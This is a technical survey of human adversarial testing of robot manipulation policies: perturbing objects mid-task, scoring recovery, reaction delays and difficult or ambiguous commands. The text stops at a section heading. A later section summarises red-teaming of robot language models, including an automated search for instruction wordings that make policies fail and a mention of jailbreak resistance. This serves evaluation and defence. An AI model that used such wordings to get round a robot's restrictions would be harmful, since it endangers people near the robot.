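# Human adversarial testing of robot manipulation policies in physical trials

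## What a human adversarial test of a robot involves

In a human adversarial test, a person deliberately interferes with a robot while it handles objects, to find out whether and how the program controlling it fails. The person might slide an object away as the gripper comes down on it, take it out of the gripper, put a lookalike beside it or change the instruction halfway through. These changes are called perturbations. People in homes and workplaces move things all the time, but in ordinary trials nobody touches anything once the robot has started.

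### The policy and its score

A policy is a learned program that controls the robot by turning camera images, the robot's own state and usually an instruction into movements. These policies mostly learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task by remote control, and the policy is trained on the recordings.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute (2025) describe such a policy for a two-armed robot. It takes in six colour images, the position and orientation of each gripper, how far each gripper is open, and one instruction in plain language. It outputs 20 numbers for each of the next 16 time steps, giving each gripper's target position, orientation and opening. The robot carries out eight steps, at ten steps a second, before the policy computes new ones from fresh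 images. Engineers call such a batch of movements an action chunk. Because the robot acts on old images for most of a second, it can be slow to react when somebody moves the object.

A generalist policy is meant to do many tasks in many places without retraining for each. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which extend a model trained on images and text so that it outputs robot actions. General-purpose AI models can now serve as generalist policies too. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLAs and three general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on robots at 124 sites in September and October 2026. The general-purpose models were competitive with the VLAs. Even with nobody interfering, no system exceeded 13% success in any of six task categories. A tester who sees a robot fail after a perturbation therefore cannot assume that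 the perturbation caused the failure.

A rollout is one attempt at one task, from the starting scene to success, failure or timeout. A nominal trial is a rollout in which nobody interferes. In a separate part of their study, Nguyen and colleagues trained each VLA on 100 demonstrations of a task, then gave it 25 nominal trials. In one task, a single arm with three cameras faces a table with an upright mug and a coaster set apart from it. The robot is told to place the mug on the coaster and has 20 seconds to do it.

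The simplest score is the success rate, the share of rollouts in which the mug ends up fully supported by the coaster. The progress score gives partial credit. For the mug there are four steps: grasp and lift it, bring it to the coaster, set it down touching the coaster, and leave it fully supported with the gripper open. If rollout $n$ completes $s_n$ of $K$ steps, then over $N$ rollouts

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{rollout } n \text{ succeeds}], \qquad \text{progress score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{s_n}{K}.$$

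The five VLAs did very unequally on this one task:

| Policy | Progress score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| MolmoAct2 | 86% | 56% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 66% | 48% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 35% | 12% |
| G0.5 | 35% | 0% |

The bottom two rows show why a test should report both how often a policy finishes the task and how many steps it completes on average. GR00T N1.7 finished the task in three of 25 rollouts and averaged about one of the four steps in the other 22. G0.5 never finished the task but averaged 1.4 steps.

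Partial credit is harder to assign when a tester interferes. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a network for comparing policies across seven universities, evaluators gave 0 to 100 points for the furthest progress a policy made. Such a score does not fall when a tester takes the mug away, so a robot that went back for the mug and ran out of time gets the same score as one that froze. An adversarial test also needs something like the recovery rate that *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks run mainly in simulation, uses for its longer scenarios. This rate is the share of visible physical failures after which the robot still completes the same task.

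### A tester and a mug

Suppose a tester now interferes with the mug task, using one perturbation per rollout so that each failure has only one new candidate cause. Before each rollout, the tester notes the policy version (or a code for it), the exact instruction, and the positions of the mug and coaster. A photograph helps the tester reset the scene. Barreiros and colleagues overlaid an image of the desired setup on the live camera view so that operators could match it. During the rollout, the computer records every camera image, robot state and action with a timestamp.

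In one rollout, the tester slides the mug ten centimetres to the left as the gripper descends. The tester needs to record the distance, the direction, the moment, and how close the gripper was. A person judges the moment by eye, while a simulator can standardise it. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of mid-task changes, triggers each change when the gripper first enters a set region around the object. The most obvious failure is that the gripper closes where the mug used to be, but it can also fail to close at all. In the physical trials of *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), experimenters moved a hanging ornament just before the robot picked it up, and success fell by 47%, mainly because the gripper reached the right place and then did not close. A careless tester would log both failures as "missed grasp", although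 they belong to different failure modes (classes of failures that share a cause).

In another rollout, the tester waits until the robot has lifted the mug, then pulls the mug out of the gripper and puts it back on the table. The tester should record where the mug went, whether the robot tried again, whether the second grasp held, and how long all this took. With a 20-second limit chosen for undisturbed trials, a slow recovery may count as a failure, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether to stop the clock. *FlowDPG* (2026) includes a physical version of this test with small objects and a tray. The policy picked the object up again in 78% of 50 trials, and in 92% after further training on the robot. The policy did respectably even before that training because the scene looks much like the start of that stage once the object is back in the tray.

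Some rollouts will never reach the planned perturbation. If the robot fails to lift the mug, the tester cannot pull it away, and the log should record that the perturbation did not take place. This also happens in simulation, where Zhang and colleagues found that, depending on the policy, up to about 12% of cases either never reached the planned event or ended before the policy received a new image. They kept those cases in the success rate and reported the coverage separately, which seems right.

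Next the tester puts a second mug beside the first. The instruction still refers to "the mug", so someone must decide in advance whether either mug is acceptable. The log records which mug the gripper reached for and whether it knocked over the other.

Last, while the robot is holding the mug in the air, the tester changes the instruction to "put the mug next to the coaster". The tester logs the old and new wording, the time of the change, and a new success criterion, because a mug on the coaster now counts as a failure. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark that also changes instructions mid-task, allows only rewordings that keep the same goal. This avoids the need for a new success criterion but tests less than changing the goal does.

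After the rollout, someone fills in a short form. The annotators in *RoboLineage* (2026) recorded the outcome, the phase in which the attempt failed, any safety flags and whether the robot recovered. For an adversarial test, the form should also describe the perturbation.

### Tester, scorer and safety operator

A test session involves three jobs. The tester applies the perturbations or gives the difficult commands. The scorer, a person or a program, judges whether the rollout succeeded and how much of the task the robot completed. The safety operator watches for danger to people, the robot and objects, and can stop the arm.

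One person often does most or all of the work in a trial. In *RoboArena*, a single evaluator arranges the scene, writes the instruction, runs the policies and scores them. The operators whom Nguyen and colleagues hired ran the trials, reset the tables and assessed the results, and evaluators could end a rollout that risked damage. One person can manage these tasks when they only have to watch the robot during a rollout. A tester who is also handling a mug has less attention left for the arm, and then has to judge whether their own perturbation worked.

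Work in one job can also affect the results recorded in another. When an evaluator stopped a rollout for safety, Nguyen and colleagues gave it zero progress and counted it as a failure. They stopped testing one policy on a drawer task after a single trial and another on a microwave task after nine, and scored all the remaining trials as zero. This rule is defensible for nominal trials, but in an adversarial test the operator may stop the robot because the tester's hand was too close. Such stops need a separate category, because otherwise the tester's action would count against the policy.

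Some groups split the work. For newly submitted policies, Atreya and colleagues use a specially trained evaluator who stands ready to intervene, and they compare this person to the test driver of a self-driving car. In *RoboDojo* (2026), three evaluators independently score each recorded trial without knowing which policy they are watching, and the final score is their average. In *EndoRSI* (2026), which tests a robot that steers an endoscope, separate people operated the robot, recorded events live and evaluated the video. But the video evaluators could not see when somebody had pressed the emergency stop, so the count of safety events had to come from the live record. The mug test has the same problem, since a camera may not show whether the mug slipped or the tester pulled it.

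Barreiros and colleagues measured how often scorers disagree in trials without interference. They had a second group re-check about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical rollouts, and the two groups disagreed on success in 2.31% of cases and on the detailed yes/no questions in 6.25%. Disagreement is probably higher when a person interferes with the robot, because scorers have more events to judge.

### Finding, counting and comparing failures

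The tester's approach should depend on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to find any failure can improvise, dropping tactics the robot handles well and pursuing those that give it trouble. One clear video proves that the failure can happen. The results of such a session can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because eight failures in ten attempts may reflect a weak policy or a clever tester.

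To estimate how often a policy fails, testers have to decide in advance which perturbations to use, how large they are, when they occur and how many rollouts to run. Barreiros and colleagues treat each rollout as a coin toss with an unknown probability of success, which assumes that the rollouts are independent and come from the same range of conditions. A tester who improvises breaks that assumption, because each new perturbation depends on how the last one went. Even when the assumption holds, a small sample leaves the success rate uncertain. For example, MolmoAct2 succeeded in 14 of 25 rollouts on the mug task, which gives a 95% credible interval of about 37% to 73% under a uniform prior.

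The estimate also needs nominal trials for comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran every simulated case twice, once with the event and once without, with identical actions up to the event. In their results, the drop in success rate alone would make the weakest policy look the most robust. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, 11.0 percentage points, but it also had the lowest success rate without the event, 26.1%, and the event made it fail in 56.1% of the runs it otherwise completed. MolmoAct2 had a larger drop, 13.4 points, but failed in only 20.8% of such runs.

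To compare two policies, evaluators must treat them equally, but the test conditions need not represent any particular setting. In *RoboArena*, evaluators choose any scene and task they like, then run two policies back to back from closely matched starting positions without knowing which is which. They give each a progress score, state which they prefer and write down why. Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same score and still preferred one, for instance because it moved more confidently. Barreiros and colleagues deliberately made their tasks hard, aiming for a success rate of around 50%, because two policies that always succeed can't be ranked. They point out that this makes the absolute success rate almost arbitrary.

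The hard part for a human tester is treating policies equally. A simulator can replay the same actions up to the instant the mug moves. In physical trials, two policies will approach the mug along different paths and at different speeds, so even if the tester slides the mug the same way, each policy will be in a different situation when it moves.

### Before the start or during the run

The tester could also have changed the starting scene by moving the mug ten centimetres before the robot started, which is easier to arrange. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* calls a change that is set before the run and then left alone a static shift. It calls a change made during the run, in response to what has happened so far, a runtime intervention.

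Many published robustness results come from tests that change only the starting scene. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) defines a visual perturbation as a change in the initial camera images. *RoboSnap* (2026) lists six physical perturbations, all made before the policy takes over: shifting the object about 10 cm, adding cubes and fruit, switching off the light, spreading a tablecloth, moving the camera and starting the arm in a different pose. Barreiros and colleagues tested physical distribution shift with unfamiliar objects, clutter and a different robot station, all in place from the start. Mao and colleagues also begin their recovery tests in a changed scene, where a grasp has already failed or an object has already been knocked over. In a separate test, a person moves a coffee machine while the robot is pouring beans into it.

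Timing matters because a change made before the run starts appears in the policy's first image. When the change comes later, the arm is already in a position that suited the old scene, and movements computed from old images may still be queued. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*, tested both kinds of change on a physical two-armed robot that succeeded in 62% of undisturbed trials. New lighting lowered the success rate by 1 percentage point, new objects by 4 and a new scene by 6. The rate fell by 9 points when a person moved the object during the run.

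Interfering during a run can lower a policy's success rate more or less than making the same kind of change before the run. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that one policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the place where the object must go was changed before the run, and 29.2% when it moved during the run. With camera changes, success was 6.3% when the change came before the run and 60.8% when it came during the run, perhaps because a policy that has nearly finished before the camera shifts may have little left to do. A tester's effect on a policy during a run therefore can't be predicted by applying a fixed discount to its results for changed starting scenes.

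An average success rate can hide the difference between tests in which a person interferes with a working robot and tests in which only the setup changes. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) reports 69% success across ten physical "disturbances" on four tasks. In four of the ten, a person disturbs the object after the start, and success averages 65%. In the other six, which use new objects, new layouts and distractors, it averages 72%. The gap may be chance with so few conditions, but only the 65% figure measures success under human interference.

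## Moving objects, breaking grasps and adding clutter

A person who interferes with a working robot can make its policy fail in two main ways. The robot may still be carrying out movements that the policy computed before the change, so it responds too late. Or the policy may see the changed scene in time but still choose poor movements because it was not trained on anything similar. Faster computing reduces the delay but does little to help the policy handle unfamiliar scenes.

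### How long the robot takes to react

Once a robot starts an action chunk, new camera images have no effect on the arm until the policy has computed the next chunk. *DSDyn-VLA* (2026) calls the robot "blind" during this time.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out how long the blindness lasts. Let $t_e$ be the time the robot spends on actions between observations, and $t_c$ the time the policy needs to compute. If the tester pushes the object just before an observation, the robot responds after $t_c$. If the push comes just after one, the robot first has to reach the next observation and then wait for the computation. For a robot that keeps moving while the policy computes, and a push that is equally likely at any moment,

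$$t_{\text{worst}} = t_e + t_c, \qquad t_{\text{average}} = \tfrac{1}{2}t_e + t_c.$$

A robot that stops to compute is slower, with a worst case of $t_e + 2t_c$ and an average of $\tfrac{1}{2}t_e + \tfrac{3}{2}t_c$.

Suppose a policy runs 0.5 s of actions before it takes a new image and needs 0.1 s to compute. If a tester pushes an object at 0.3 m/s just after an observation, the object moves 18 cm in the 0.6 s before the robot can respond. That is about twice the 85 mm opening of the Robotiq 2F-85, a common gripper used in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*. The table shows how this distance changes with other settings.

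| Actions between observations | Computing time | Average delay | Worst delay | Distance moved, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, robot stops to compute | 0.1 s | 0.40 s | 0.70 s | 21 cm |
| 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 0.35 s | 0.60 s | 18 cm |
| 0.5 s | 0.05 s | 0.30 s | 0.55 s | 16.5 cm |
| 0.25 s | 0.1 s | 0.225 s | 0.35 s | 10.5 cm |
| 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.15 s | 0.20 s | 6 cm |
| 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 0.075 s | 0.10 s | 3 cm |

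Halving the computing time reduces the worst case by only 1.5 cm, while halving the time between observations reduces it by 7.5 cm. The two-armed policy in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* runs 0.8 s of actions between observations, so with the same 0.1 s of computing its worst case would be 27 cm.

Even the last row may not be fast enough. A block 3 cm wide leaves 2.75 cm of slack on each side of an 85 mm gripper, and a block moving at 0.3 m/s crosses that in 0.09 s. The arm also needs time to travel after it starts to respond. If the tester pushes the block and then stops, the next chunk can aim at the block's new position, but if the block keeps moving, the policy has to predict where it will be. According to *Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments* (2026), most VLAs work from single images without memory,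 which makes motion hard to estimate.

Shortening the time between observations has drawbacks. A robot that moves continuously needs enough actions to last through the next computation, so $t_e$ cannot be shorter than $t_c$. Successive chunks also may not join smoothly, and *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that the jumps get worse when the robot moves while the policy computes. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) counts everything from camera capture to sending the command as part of the delay, and finds that the total varies from moment to moment with network and processor load. A tester who wants to use the formulas should therefore measure the whole delay on the robot.

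Another way to react faster is to use a smaller model. In *DynamicVLA*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a VLA with 0.4 billion parameters for grasping moving objects. Replacing its image encoder with a slower one raised computing time from 0.226 s to 0.523 s, and success in simulation fell from 47% to 29%. With the original encoder, success fell to 36% when the robot had to finish each chunk before computing the next, and to 40% when it carried out the first actions of each new chunk even though their intended time had passed. By Lu and colleagues' formula, the full system still takes up to 0.45 s to react, during which an object at 0.3 m/s moves about 14 cm. Small models may also understand scenes and instructions less well, and Xie and colleagues describe a tension between semantic understanding and speed.

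Lu and colleagues kept the large model but had it compute the next action in one step instead of ten. The robot receives that action while the model refines the later ones. *DSDyn-VLA* adds a fast component that corrects the current chunk of actions at every time step. Both are attractive for adversarial tests because the robot can respond without waiting for a whole new plan.

### Moving the target

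When a tester moves a mug while the gripper is still far away, the arm is in a pose from which many demonstrations approached an object. If the mug's new position is within the range of the training data, the policy can usually aim at it after finishing its current chunk of actions.

Later in the approach, the gripper is low and close to where the mug used to be. Few demonstrations show a low gripper with the mug ten centimetres to one side. The robot may close its gripper on air or not close it at all, and it may now also hit the mug with the side of a finger as it corrects its path.

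In *Imagining Recovery*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing by moving the target 12 cm when the arm was 30%, 55% or 75% of the way through its approach. Across ten long simulated tasks, with 200 episodes at each point, the VLA π0.5 completed 51.0%, 43.5% and 37.0% of episodes, respectively. Timing therefore seems to matter for this kind of perturbation, although they describe policies as nearly insensitive to the timing of physical perturbations, which is true of the average over the four kinds they tested.

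The comparison also suggests that short chunks are not enough to handle a moved target. X-VLA, which runs 30 actions without a new image, succeeded in only 6.2% of episodes with a moved target, but OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time, succeeded in only 3.2%. OpenVLA was the weakest policy overall, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of chunk length.

π0.5 succeeded less often when the target was tipped over (28.0%) than when it was moved (43.8%). A tipped object stays in roughly the same place, but a grasp learned on upright objects no longer fits it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues separately tested whether the gripper could pick up tipped objects at all, using a motion planner that calculates the arm's path from the object's known position. The gripper picked up an upright porcelain mug in 98% of attempts and a tipped one in 64%, but it could never pick up a tipped book, which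 was wider than the open gripper. Testers should check that the gripper can pick up the tipped object, since failure on an impossible task gives no information about the policy.

### Breaking a grasp or undoing a finished step

When a tester pulls a mug out of a closed gripper, the view from a wrist camera changes abruptly and the fingers close further. Many policies receive the width of the gripper's opening as an input, so they have evidence that the grasp has failed. But in demonstrations of carrying a mug to a coaster, the mug stays in the gripper throughout, so the policy may continue to the coaster and open the empty gripper over it.

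In simulation, Zhang, Liu and colleagues forced the gripper open while the robot was carrying an object, and π0.5 still completed 65.0% of episodes. Six of the seven policies they tested succeeded more often after a drop than after the target was moved or tipped or the arm was knocked. A dropped object tends to land near the gripper, perhaps in a position like the ones the robot ordinarily grasps from. A person who pulls the object away can put it down anywhere, which is probably harder for the robot to recover from. *CarryOn* (2026), also in simulation, both makes the robot lose its hold and shifts the object 12 cm.

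A robot can also check explicitly whether its last action worked. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a person pulled a door out of a humanoid robot's hand four times from the other side. After each opening movement, the robot's software checked whether the door panel was where it should have been, and tried again if it wasn't. The person also blocked the doorway once, and the robot waited. The run took 65 s. Engineers wrote these checks and fallbacks by hand, whereas a policy trained purely by imitation has no such check unless it has learned one. This was a single run, so it shows only that the approach can work.

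Undoing a finished step leaves the arm and the scene at different stages of the task. Suppose the robot has opened a drawer and is bringing a mug to it when the tester closes the drawer. The drawer now looks as it did at the start, but the arm is in a pose from later in the task. A policy without memory may reopen the drawer simply because it is closed, or it may press the mug against the drawer's front. Memory can help a robot keep track of an object inside a closed drawer, but it can also make a planner skip a step that the tester has undone.

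Earlier research showed both kinds of recovery. In *Inner Monologue* (2022), people made a robot's individual skills fail, and a language model that received reports of success or failure could trigger another attempt. In *Diffusion Policy* (2023), experimenters moved a block after the robot had pushed it into place and was moving away, and the robot went back to correct the block's position. These early results were promising, but the systems were narrower than today's generalist policies.

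Newer policies still struggle when they have to repair the scene before they can continue. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, collected 2,178 simulated situations in which a robot's own mistakes had disrupted a task. They sorted these by what the robot had to do next:

| Required recovery | Success of π0 on one group of tasks |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same action | 56.4% |
| Adapt the action to a small change | 41.9% |
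| Restore the target object first | 24.6% |
| Clear or repair something else first | 8.4% |

On the largest group of tasks, none of the six policies ever recovered when something other than the target was in the way. Closing a drawer poses a similar problem, so a tester who does that will probably cause more failures than one who makes the robot drop something.

### Blocking the camera and adding clutter

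A hand in front of a camera removes information without changing the task. The policy usually gets no signal that the view is blocked, so it processes the hand as part of the scene. If another camera still shows the target, the robot may continue normally. Otherwise, a policy that works from single images immediately loses the target's position, and any change behind the hand stays hidden until the hand moves away. With the settings in the worked example, covering the only useful camera for two seconds could increase the reaction delay from 0.6 s to as much as 2.6 s.

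In *Diffusion Policy*, an experimenter waved a hand in front of a camera for three seconds. The arm jittered slightly but still completed its task. This was a mild test because the block stayed where it was. Moving the block while covering the camera would show whether the policy can find it again.

A tester's hand is also visible to the robot's cameras during most other perturbations, which complicates comparisons with simulation, where objects usually move without a hand in view. As a control, testers can reach into the scene in some trials without touching anything. If the policy fails in those trials too, the hand itself is contributing to the failures.

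Adding a distractor gives the policy another object to respond to without moving the target. A distractor that looks like the target may draw the gripper to the wrong place, and any distractor can block the arm or get knocked into the target. A missed grasp in a crowded scene could have either cause, so testers should try them separately, with lookalikes away from the arm's path and dissimilar objects in it. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark for physical robots, grades tasks partly by the number of distractors. Its towel-folding task has up to two, and the robot must fold the towel of the right colour.

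Clutter can reduce a robot's success rate more than a person's interference does. In *RL-100* (2025), a robot pushing a T-shaped block into place succeeded in every trial, both when nobody interfered and when a person repeatedly dragged the block. Its success rate fell to 80% when other objects of various shapes were in the workspace.

Moving objects irrelevant to the task may have little effect. In physical trials, Zhang, Liu and colleagues had an operator move all three objects on a table mid-task. They then used synthetic images to predict which changes would alter the policy's movements. In 11 of 13 episodes, only the target mattered. A crowded table would be a harder test, since more objects would lie near the arm's path.

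### When people interfere with physical robots

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* provides the clearest comparison of policies under human interference. As described earlier, experimenters moved the ornament (a Chinese knot) before the robot picked it up. They also moved a bin as the gripper approached its lid, a T-shaped block while the robot was pushing it, and a spoon just before the grasp. They ran 15 trials per task and method in each condition. All four training methods used human corrections. HG-DAgger imitates them, while HIL-SERL, ConRFT and the researchers' own SiLRI also use reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

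| Method | Close bin | Push block | Hang knot | Pick up spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 93% → 7% | 53% → 27% | 53% → 27% | 87% → 27% |
| HIL-SERL | 93% → 33% | 27% → 20% | 0% → 0% | 47% → 27% |
| ConRFT | 100% → 47% | 47% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 87% → 60% |
| SiLRI | 100% → 93% | 67% → 47% | 100% → 53% | 87% → 80% |

Each cell gives the success rate without interference, then with it. Pooled over the four tasks, HG-DAgger fell from 72% to 22% and SiLRI from 88% to 68%. With 15 trials per cell, one rollout changes a success rate by almost 7 points, so small differences mean little. All four methods closed the bin in at least 93% of undisturbed trials, but under interference their success ranged from 7% to 93%. The undisturbed success rates on this task therefore did not predict how well each method would handle interference.

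Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested π0.5 on a physical arm after training it on 100 demonstrations for each of three skills. It succeeded in 58 of 60 trials without interference, but in only 4 of 20 when the operator rearranged the objects on the table. Reaction delay can explain little of this drop, because the controller froze the arm while the operator moved the objects and took a new image before the policy resumed.

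With the researchers' recovery system, the same policy succeeded in 19 of 20 such trials. The system moves the arm, and the objects if necessary, to positions from which the policy should be able to continue. In some trials, however, this meant undoing the tester's change, and a person who moves a cup at home may want it to stay there.

In *RL-100*, people pulled a towel during folding, twisted against a robot's unscrewing motion for up to four seconds, and pushed and dragged a box during folding. The success rate was 90% for towel folding at each of two stages and 100% for the other tasks. Without interference, it was 100% for all of them. In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) shifted either the gripper or the target in 90 physical trials across three tasks, and their robot completed only 61.1% even with a recovery method.

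Chen and colleagues' two-armed robot, described earlier, lost 9 points when a person moved the object, whereas HG-DAgger lost 86 on the bin. These results are too far apart to summarize as a single "human interference penalty", and the tasks, the size and timing of the push, and the training all differ. Xie and colleagues left out physical disturbance trials because they could not reliably reproduce the strength and contact of each push for every policy. In their other physical tests, a second robot arm set the objects moving along fixed paths, with 960 trials per policy.

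### Why recovery is hard, and how correction data helps

People who record demonstrations usually try to do the task well, and researchers often discard clumsy attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues removed idle movements and any episode that failed a quality check. The resulting policy is trained on many examples of how to continue along a good path but almost none of how to return to it. After a push, it may make a small error, which leads to a less familiar situation and then a larger error.

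Shin and colleagues found evidence that policies often have the skills to recover from a disturbance but don't use them. Their policy generates an image of a future state and then computes actions to reach it, but an image generated after a disturbance can be a poor guide. When they instead gave the policy an image it had generated before the disturbance, without changing its weights, average success in simulation rose from 56.3% to 74.0%. This version was given the time of the disturbance. When the robot had to detect the disturbance from its own joints and gripper, success was 64.4%, so more than half of the gain depended on being given the timing.

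Training on correction data is meant to address this problem. A person watches the robot, takes over when it starts to go wrong and steers it back, and the policy learns from the recording how to recover. This helps most when the corrections cover the kinds of situation the policy will later face. HG-DAgger trains on such data, yet it nearly always failed when someone moved the bin. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to a limited set of states.

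Letting the robot practise seems to widen that set. SiLRI combined corrections with reinforcement learning and still closed the moved bin in 93% of trials. *RL-100* used an average of 115 human demonstrations per task, followed by about 1,000 of the robot's own attempts. The comparison in the table above favours practice. But HIL-SERL and ConRFT also practised and did much worse than SiLRI on the bin, so practice alone is not enough. Training a policy against an adversary that tries to break its grasp also exposes it to difficult situations.

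Adding recovery examples to an existing policy's training has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues used remote control to record 3,184 recoveries and mixed them with ordinary demonstrations. Average recovery success rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for one policy and from 20.8% to 25.4% for another, while success on ordinary tasks barely changed. Shin and colleagues tried three ways of retraining their policy on recovery attempts. All three reduced success on ordinary tasks, from 93.2% to between 66% and 79%, and success after disturbances. In *Recova* (2026), by contrast, researchers retrained policies over four rounds of data collection on physical robots, and success rose while people had to intervene less often.

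A separate recovery routine avoids retraining the policy. *CarryOn* uses one that checks the scene again and makes up to three attempts, with a grasp 2 cm lower than before. A basic version raised completion from 32% to 50% in 770 simulated failure situations. Such a routine is easier to inspect than a retrained policy, but someone has to work out in advance what it should do.

### Measuring recovery

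If a tester perturbs $M$ rollouts and the robot then completes the task in $R$ of them, the recovery rate is $R/M$. The time to recover is the time from the end of the perturbation until the robot regains what it lost, such as its grasp on a mug. The number of retries is how many times the robot attempts the interrupted step again.

For adversarial tests, $M$ should count perturbations. In Mao and colleagues' version of the recovery rate, it counts visible failures, which would leave out a policy's best rollouts, such as those in which it smoothly follows a moved mug and never visibly fails.

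The recovery rate also doesn't distinguish a robot that stops harmlessly from one that drives its gripper into the table, so testers should report unsafe endings separately. In the physical trials of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, which included changed instructions as well as physical perturbations, 21 of 100 rollouts ended in a collision or an emergency stop without the recovery system, and five did with it.

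Time to recover can be measured only in rollouts where the robot recovers, which can make a weak policy look fast. Suppose one policy recovers in 18 of 20 rollouts with a median of 12 s, and another in 5 of 20 with a median of 6 s. The second policy may look faster only because it fails in all the cases that take longer. It is fairer to report the share of all disturbed rollouts in which the robot has recovered by 5 s, 10 s, 20 s and so on. The time limit also matters, because recovery can be slow. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' system took a median of 9.7 s to plan a recovery and 8.8 s to carry it out, which would use up nearly all of the 20 s allowed in the mug task described earlier.

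A robot may make few retries because it succeeded immediately or because it froze, and many because it is persistent or because it keeps closing its gripper in the same empty spot. Retries can also do damage. Liu and colleagues found that policies tended to repeat failed actions, often with increasingly severe consequences. Testers should therefore note whether each retry aimed at the object's new position and whether it left the scene better or worse.

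Liu and colleagues measure consistency as one minus the standard deviation of recovery rates across tasks, so a policy that never recovered would get a perfect score. They conclude from this measure that policies based on video-prediction models recover more stably than ordinary VLAs. But in each of the four task groups, one of the two policies they praise had the lowest or joint-lowest success at simply repeating an action, so these policies may score well largely because they fail consistently.

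## Ambiguous and adversarial commands

A tester can make a robot fail just by giving it a difficult instruction. If someone moves a mug, the robot should still do the same task, but after a difficult instruction it may be right to ask a question, decline, or do something slightly different.

### Six kinds of difficult command

How a robot fails depends on which kind of model processes the instruction. In one design, a language model acts as a planner. It takes the instruction and a camera image, then calls skills such as "pick up the mug", which a separate controller carries out. Because the planner produces text, it can ask a question or refuse. In the other design, a vision-language-action model (VLA) maps words and images directly to motion. It can only output movements, so it cannot tell the user that there is no red cup. The closest it can come is staying still, but people rarely record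 demonstrations of a robot doing nothing.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model plans and communicates with people while a vision-language-action (VLA) model moves the robot.

| Command | Good response | Likely planner failure | Likely VLA failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording: "set the cup on the drinks mat" | Do the usual task | Calls the wrong skill | Unfamiliar words lead to poor movements |
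| Ambiguous reference: "pick up the mug" (there are two) | Ask, or take either if it doesn't matter | Picks one without asking | Reaches for whichever looks more familiar |
| False presupposition: "pick up the red cup" (there is none) | Report that it is missing | Plans around an invented cup | Grasps another object or empty air |
| Contradiction or change of mind: "no, leave it on the table" | Ask, or follow the latest wish | Ignores one requirement, or finishes the current skill first | Continues the task that the scene suggests |
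| Unsafe request: "put the spray can on the stove" | Decline and leave the scene safe | Plans it like any other task | Attempts it |

The sixth kind is deliberate manipulation, in which someone tries to talk a robot's language model out of its restrictions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives a reported resistance of 99.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

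### Rewording the same request

Rewording should be the easiest of these tests, because the robot already knows how to do the task. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, automated the search for wordings that make a policy fail. They looked for a varied set of instructions $c_1, \dots, c_N$ that solves

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_N \,\in\, F} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, c_i) - \text{Div}(c_1,\dots,c_N),$$

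where $R$ is 1 if policy $\pi$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $\text{Div}$ measures how varied the instructions are, and $F$ contains the feasible ones.

GPT-4o was given a picture of the scene and a terse task label, such as "turn off light", and was asked for instructions that a person might plausibly give but that would be hard for the robot. The picture let it tailor the instructions to the scene. For example, "Pick up the stuff on the table" is a fair command if the table holds only a can. GPT-4o wrote five sets of instructions, and a program kept the most varied set. The policy then attempted each instruction in simulation, and the ones it failed were added to the prompt as examples for the next round.

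| Policy | Test | Original instructions | Generated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser | 27 tasks in CALVIN | about 90% | 53% |
| 3D-Diffuser | 18 tasks in RLBench | 79% | 3% |
| OpenVLA | Picking up a Coke can | 76% | 31% |

The last two drops occurred without feedback, because the first batch of instructions was already hard enough. Just asking GPT-4o to rephrase the original CALVIN instructions lowered success to 67%. GR-1, which was not used in the search, also tended to fail on instructions that made 3D-Diffuser fail. One command for opening a drawer, "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself", never worked.

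Some of the generated instructions did not quite describe the task. Karnik and colleagues list seven on which OpenVLA failed to pick up the can, and three of them ask it only to grasp, grip or reach for the can. A policy could do exactly that and still be counted as failing. Similarly, one original RLBench instruction names the white jar, but the generated version doesn't say which jar. Rewording therefore probably has a smaller effect than the table suggests, though OpenVLA also failed on "Move towards the table and use your arm to pick up the red can", which is clear. Human testers have the same problem, and a simple remedy is to have a second person read each instruction and say what the robot should do.

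### When a VLA ignores the words

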